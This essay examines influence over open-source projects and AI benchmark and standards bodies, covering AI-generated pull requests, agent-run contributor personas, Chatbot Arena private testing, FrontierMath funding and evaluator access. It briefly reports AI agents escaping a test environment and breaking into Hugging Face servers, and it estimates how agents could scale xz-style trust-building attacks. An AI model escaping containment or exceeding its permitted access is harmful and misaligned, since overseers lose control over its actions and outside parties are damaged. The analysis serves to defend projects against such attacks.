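Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined pull requests (proposed code changes) that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. Their number rose from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely accepted them and typically closed them within three days. Submitters disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of cases. The sample depends on maintainers' judgement, sometimes no more than "looks AI to me", so it probably includes some human-written code. It also leaves out AI patches good enough to escape notice.

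Some contributors to Apache DataFusion, a database engine that volunteers maintain, have submitted more than ten changes in a day. Lamb (2026), one of its maintainers, says in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* that his review comments often got what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes. Saucer (2026), who also works on DataFusion, reports in *That pure AI contribution is not contributing much* that he received three AI-written solutions to one problem in a day. He says most such changes come from people with little experience and often almost no history on GitHub, and he thinks they want to help or to earn credentials. Neil (2026) is more suspicious in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, because successful contributions impress employers and an agent can now find a project, find a fault in it and submit the repair. He describes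 one contributor who had done almost nothing on GitHub from late 2018 until a couple of weeks earlier.

None of these three maintainers describes an attempt to gain control. But a person who uses an agent to look like a committed contributor to get a job is already doing most of what an attacker would do. Jia Tan wrote more than 500 patches. At three hours each, that is 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work. If an agent wrote the patches and the operator spent 15 minutes checking each one, the operator would need only 125 hours, and could run 12 such personas in the time one used to take. These hours are guesses, but even if they are far off, the time saved would be large.

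A persona run by an agent would still have to wait about as long as Tan did for commit access. But waiting now takes the operator almost no effort, since they can leave several personas at work in different projects and see which maintainer grants access first.

### How projects have responded

Projects have mostly restricted contributions from strangers. DataFusion limited how many open changes one person may have. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security faults, and GitHub began letting projects accept changes only from people they have already added. According to *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026), Flue and tldraw refuse outside changes altogether and have their own agents do the work. The maintainers of Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, still take outside changes. They had almost 800 waiting by late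 June 2026 and now use teams of agents to sort, reproduce and review them before a person decides.

Chiang (2026), in *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*, argues that these limits address the volume of contributions but not the problem of trust. In both the xz attack and the Shai-Hulud worm, malware that spread through JavaScript packages, the malicious releases came from accounts that projects already trusted. Chiang thinks projects have too few people to review changes and are careless about who keeps which permissions. This explanation fits both attacks, although a limit on newcomers would have made it harder for Tan, the xz attacker, to become trusted.

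Refusing strangers also has a drawback that grows slowly. Lamb used to put new contributors first, because the project needed programmers and teaching them would help it later. He now gives his time to people who use the software. This is a sensible test, since real use is harder to fake than a patch, but an employee of a company that runs DataFusion passes it easily, while a student who only wants to learn does not. A project that recruits its maintainers from its corporate users will gradually end up with the kind of board that the AI foundations already have. Not every maintainer wants to refuse strangers. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that 80% of the changes he receives involve AI, and says that over the past year they have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right.

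The Model Context Protocol has the most developed safeguards against capture of any project here. To become a member, the first formal rank, a contributor needs two to three months of activity, at least one accepted contribution, and sponsorship by two members or maintainers from different organisations. Existing members then have seven days to object. The sponsorship rule prevents one organisation from vouching for a newcomer alone. It would also have disqualified the unknown accounts that pressed for a second maintainer at xz Utils, because only members and maintainers can sponsor anyone. Maintainers rank higher and can accept changes in their own areas, but they may lose that right if they contribute nothing for six months, which leaves fewer forgotten accounts for an attacker to steal.

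The scheme has two weaknesses. One Core Maintainer can sponsor a new member alone, so a persona needs to convince only one busy person, as Tan did. Once two personas with different claimed employers have become members, they can also sponsor a third. Checking that the employers are real would fix the second weakness but would also exclude the anonymous volunteers on whom many projects still depend.

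## AI evaluation consortia and AI standards committees

Companies have a more direct stake in AI tests and standards than in shared software, because their products are measured against them. A chip maker wants a benchmark that its chips run quickly, and a model developer wants a safety standard that it already meets. Allied Tube packed the Boston meeting for a similar reason. But a company rarely needs to pack a meeting to influence the bodies that test AI, since it is often a member, or the testers depend on it for money and access.

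### Who joins, pays and votes

MLCommons is a consortium of more than 125 companies, academics and researchers that writes benchmarks for the AI industry. Most of the benchmarks measure how fast a computer trains or runs a model, and one, AILuminate, covers risk and reliability. As of October 2025, a company with at least 500 employees pays $90,000 to join and another $90,000 a year, and a company with 10 to 499 employees pays a fifth as much, according to MLCommons' *Get Involved*. The larger companies' fees were $75,000 each in 2024, according to MLCommons' *Join Our Community*. Companies of both sizes can vote and submit results for their own products. Nonprofits and government bodies pay the same fees but cannot vote. University faculty can join for free and vote.

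The fees are therefore an uneven defence. Twenty small companies would pay $720,000 in their first year for 20 votes, while 20 professors would pay nothing. A professor must first spend six months as an individual member, though, and individual members need the board's approval. The OpenStreetMap Foundation adopted the same two defences. Neither applies to the AILuminate working group, which is open to non-members, so anyone with enough time can help shape the safety benchmark.

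The Frontier Model Forum has a much narrower membership. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 as an industry nonprofit, and a board of representatives from member companies oversees it, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* limits admission to firms that can develop the most advanced models or deploy them at scale, and that have a record on safety, so an entryist group would first have to build a leading AI company. The forum is safe from entryism only because it openly belongs to the industry, which matters when interpreting its safety work.

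The US government's consortium has no such owners among its members. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the government's AI testing centre, set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and brought in more than 280 organisations. NIST's published member list includes Amazon, Apple, Anthropic and the independent evaluator Apollo Research. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and gave it a broader brief, which includes promoting the use of American AI. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. The trade publication MeriTalk noted that NIST had renamed the testing centre in a similar way almost a year earlier, from the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

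NIST, which runs the consortium, redirected it to follow executive orders and the government's AI plan. Entryists also try to redirect institutions, but NIST did it openly. Members who had joined to work on safety could accept the new terms or leave. Some of the old work continues, and NIST is restarting a group on chemical and biological security.

Only organisations can join NIST's AI Consortium, and NIST screens each one. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, a member must also name every person who takes part, even informally, which would make it hard to bring in false personas. Under the same rules, members may describe the consortium publicly only in one set paragraph and must clear any outside article with NIST, so a member who thought a rival was steering a task group could not easily tell the public.

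The committees that write AI standards are structured differently. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. National standards bodies appoint its experts, who draft texts by consensus in working groups. National delegations make the strategic decisions, and the national bodies cast the final vote after a public consultation. The international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, also works through national bodies, and its parent committee is the one that handled Office Open XML. In early 2025, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42.

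| Body | Who can join | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Organisations that pay, professors, approved individuals | Companies and professors have votes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Developers of the most advanced models | A board of members' representatives |
| NIST AI Consortium | Organisations that NIST has screened | NIST |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | National standards bodies |
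| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | Experts appointed by national standards bodies | National standards bodies |

### Counting companies in the European committee

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in schools, workplaces and courts, and leaves the details to standards drafted by the committee JTC 21. Once the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. JTC 21's standards can therefore gain legal effect, though the Commission had not cited any of them by February 2026.

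CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the experts, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attended. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, got round this by searching LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". The researchers also included people whom others described online as taking part, and a few whom they found through profiles for talks and conferences. They identified 143 people:

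- 54 from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55%;
- 23 from universities and think tanks (16%);
- 13 from civil society (9%);
- 29 others.

The list is incomplete, as the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that there were more than 200 registered experts. If there were exactly 200, the share working for a company or consultancy would be between 39%, if none of the 57 missing experts did, and 68%, if all of them did. The group saw no reason to suspect that one kind of expert was more likely to advertise their role, but consultants have an obvious reason to do so, since committee membership may help them win clients.

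At first the European Commission did not dispute the main finding. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials acknowledged that industry was still in the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. They added that many more experts in law and fundamental rights were taking part than in work on other safety standards.

In February 2026 the European Commission gave a different account to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Only participants can open the platform that holds the results, so outsiders cannot check how many people answered or how they were classified.

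Both counts could be right. If the 24 consultants had described themselves as independent, Corporate Europe Observatory's own sample would be 62% non-corporate. The corporate share therefore depends largely on whom the consultants work for, which they do not have to disclose. Sources told the researchers that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office.

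The count is weaker evidence about the largest technology companies. It includes four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two from Amazon and at least one from Google. Together they are at least 15 people, or about a tenth of the sample. More than half of the corporate experts were European. The case that "Big Tech" dominates depends mainly on interviews, many of them anonymous.

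According to the interviewees, a multinational may join the national standards body wherever it has a branch, so one employer can have experts in many delegations. At meetings, participants hear only an expert's name and country. One expert recalled people from seven countries making similar points in the same meeting, and said that "they all have the same line manager". A consumer advocate who had followed the committee's work also described experts from different countries defending the same company's comments.

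The national committees, which hold the votes, have a similar makeup where their membership is public. Industry supplied over half of the members in France, Britain and the Netherlands, and two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Microsoft staff regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position but may have some influence over it beforehand.

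A few participants do most of the work. An officer on one national committee estimated that 20 people followed its work closely and at most five wrote the standards. Companies therefore have more influence than a headcount suggests, because they can pay someone to do this full time. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, agreed that large corporations usually have more resources than nonprofits, even when the nonprofits do all they can. Earlier research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that most experts saw the time needed, the complexity of the process and industry's dominance as prohibitive barriers for civil society.

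The Commission defends the arrangement on the grounds that companies know the technology and will have to apply the standards. An Oracle executive wrote on LinkedIn that the firm would ensure that standards were "ethical, trustworthy, and accessible to all". Public-interest groups have some influence. The EU pays four organisations, representing small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers, a combined total of about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work. They have no vote, but the small-business group leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management.

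### A borrowed standard that failed

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI, is the best test of corporate influence in the committee. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and also edited JTC 21's work on the same subject. An expert who sat on both committees said American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt the international standard.

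Other experts objected that the standard covers an organisation's processes, while the AI Act regulates products. The standard also defined risk from the organisation's point of view, which would have let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit. After more than a year of argument, JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line and depart from it where the Act required. The Commission separately ruled the international standard unsuitable for this purpose.

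The companies had the advantage of writing the first draft, but they did not get their way, because the objectors could point to the text of a law and everybody knew that the Commission would check the result against it. The National Fire Protection Association's members had no such external check on a packed vote in Boston. The argument still delayed the work by a year, and some interviewees suspected that the companies wanted the delay so that work would move to the international committee. They offered no proof, and slow progress is normal in standards work.

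Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the secrecy in July 2025. In a letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman noted that the EU's highest court had required public access to finished standards but had not ruled on minutes or lists of participants. In her decision of November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, she found no maladministration, because the Commission reviews the standards before approving them, but she urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

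### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

A company can also influence a ranking without holding a seat or a vote on the body that produces it. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, users see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one. The operators convert the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they chose. They also found 27 private versions from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4.

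Choosing the highest of many test scores inflates the result even if no version is better than another. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each measured score by 10 points (one standard error). The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average, and the highest of ten about 15. A company that tests only one version doesn't get this increase.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A company with more of this data can learn more about what the arena's users ask and like. When the researchers raised the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest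 in the result but also a close view of how the system worked.

The operators replied that their policy on testing unreleased models was public and that any company could submit as many as it liked. They argued that new votes after a release soon cancel out a lucky score. They also objected that the related test used an AI judge and a fixed set of questions, so it did not show what would happen with human voters.

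Collecting new votes on Chatbot Arena corrects for luck in a model's ranking, but it doesn't correct for a version built to please the voters. An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4, tuned for conversation, came second on the leaderboard, while the downloadable version later ranked around 32nd. The operators said that Meta had not followed their policy as they intended, and they changed their rules.

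### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, published in November 2024 to measure AI models. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with under 2% for earlier models. The same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, later said that a contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing this earlier. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known this.

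Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch kept a separate set that OpenAI had not seen. He admitted that Epoch should have been more open. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. The gap between this score and OpenAI's own does not show that OpenAI cheated, since the public model used less computing power and Epoch used a later version of the problems.

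Nobody has shown that the money affected which problems Epoch chose or how it graded them. The harm came from keeping the funding and access secret. If they had known that the company announcing the 25% score had paid for the test and could read most of it, mathematicians might have refused to contribute, and readers would have treated the score with more caution.

### Access as a source of influence

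Independent evaluators also need access to unreleased models, internal records and staff, which only the company can provide. A company that dislikes a report can refuse that access next time. METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Declining payment removes the pressure that comes with fees, but METR still depends on the companies for access.

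In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

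OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed disagree about the reason. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

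OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell whether they broke a reasonable rule. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, and an employee can do necessary work carelessly. But even if OpenAI was right, the dismissals could make later evaluations harder, because evaluators depend on staff to explain what the records mean, and staff who do not know what they are allowed to share will probably say less. The three researchers feared that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

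### Which defences carry over

Balance rules and limits on one company's votes are difficult to apply in JTC 21, because its experts work by consensus and its votes belong to countries. A limit would have to cap the number of experts from each employer across all delegations. If every employer could send only one, Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Huawei would together fall from 14 experts to four in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample. That might remove some of the few people who write the standards, so somebody would have to pay for replacements.

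Enforcing such a limit also requires knowing who employs each expert and whom each consultant represents, but the committee's platform records only the national body that appointed them. Having experts declare their employers and clients at the start of each meeting would be simpler than a limit, would exclude nobody, and would reveal if seven people from the same employer were representing seven countries. Corporate Europe Observatory proposed the stricter step of adopting the Commission's rules for its own expert groups. The Commission refused because those rules ban conflicts of interest, which would exclude every AI provider. That is a good reason not to ban providers, but it does not apply to disclosure.

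Public minutes would help in the same way. The Commission objects that publishing working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, private bodies that sell their standards. This objection is more persuasive for draft standards than for a list of who attended and what they proposed. In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new standardisation law with requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, according to Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026), but the EU's legislators still have to agree to it.

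Academics quoted in the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* want a more drastic remedy, a second track on which the Commission would preside over drafting. The existing bodies would still write standards that make products work together. The second track would reduce companies' control, but it would need officials with enough technical knowledge and would concentrate power in one institution.

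Keeping test questions secret protects a benchmark only if its funder cannot see them either. Epoch's separate set was a sensible safeguard because it let Epoch compare a model's results on problems OpenAI had seen with its results on problems OpenAI had not seen. Secret questions do not stop a company from running repeated private tests and choosing its best result. To address this, Singh and colleagues proposed limiting the number of private versions each company can test and banning the withdrawal of scores. The simplest step would be to publish the number of attempts next to each score, so that readers could adjust for them.

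Funding that does not depend on results is necessary but, as FrontierMath shows, not sufficient. A benchmark's contract should also let its makers name the funder from the start and withhold some of the questions from the funder. MLCommons spreads its costs over many companies, so no single company can threaten to stop the work, but nearly all its paying voters share an interest in benchmarks that make the industry look good. Giving votes to the nonprofits and government bodies that already pay full fees would add some balance at no cost.

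An evaluator's dependence on access is the hardest problem to fix with membership rules, because the company is not trying to control the evaluator from inside. A written agreement could help if it specified, before an investigation began, which records the evaluator may see, which employees may speak to it, what they may share, and that the company cannot block publication. It would protect the company's secrets better than an informal understanding, and an employee in Korbak's position would have known in advance what counted as a breach.
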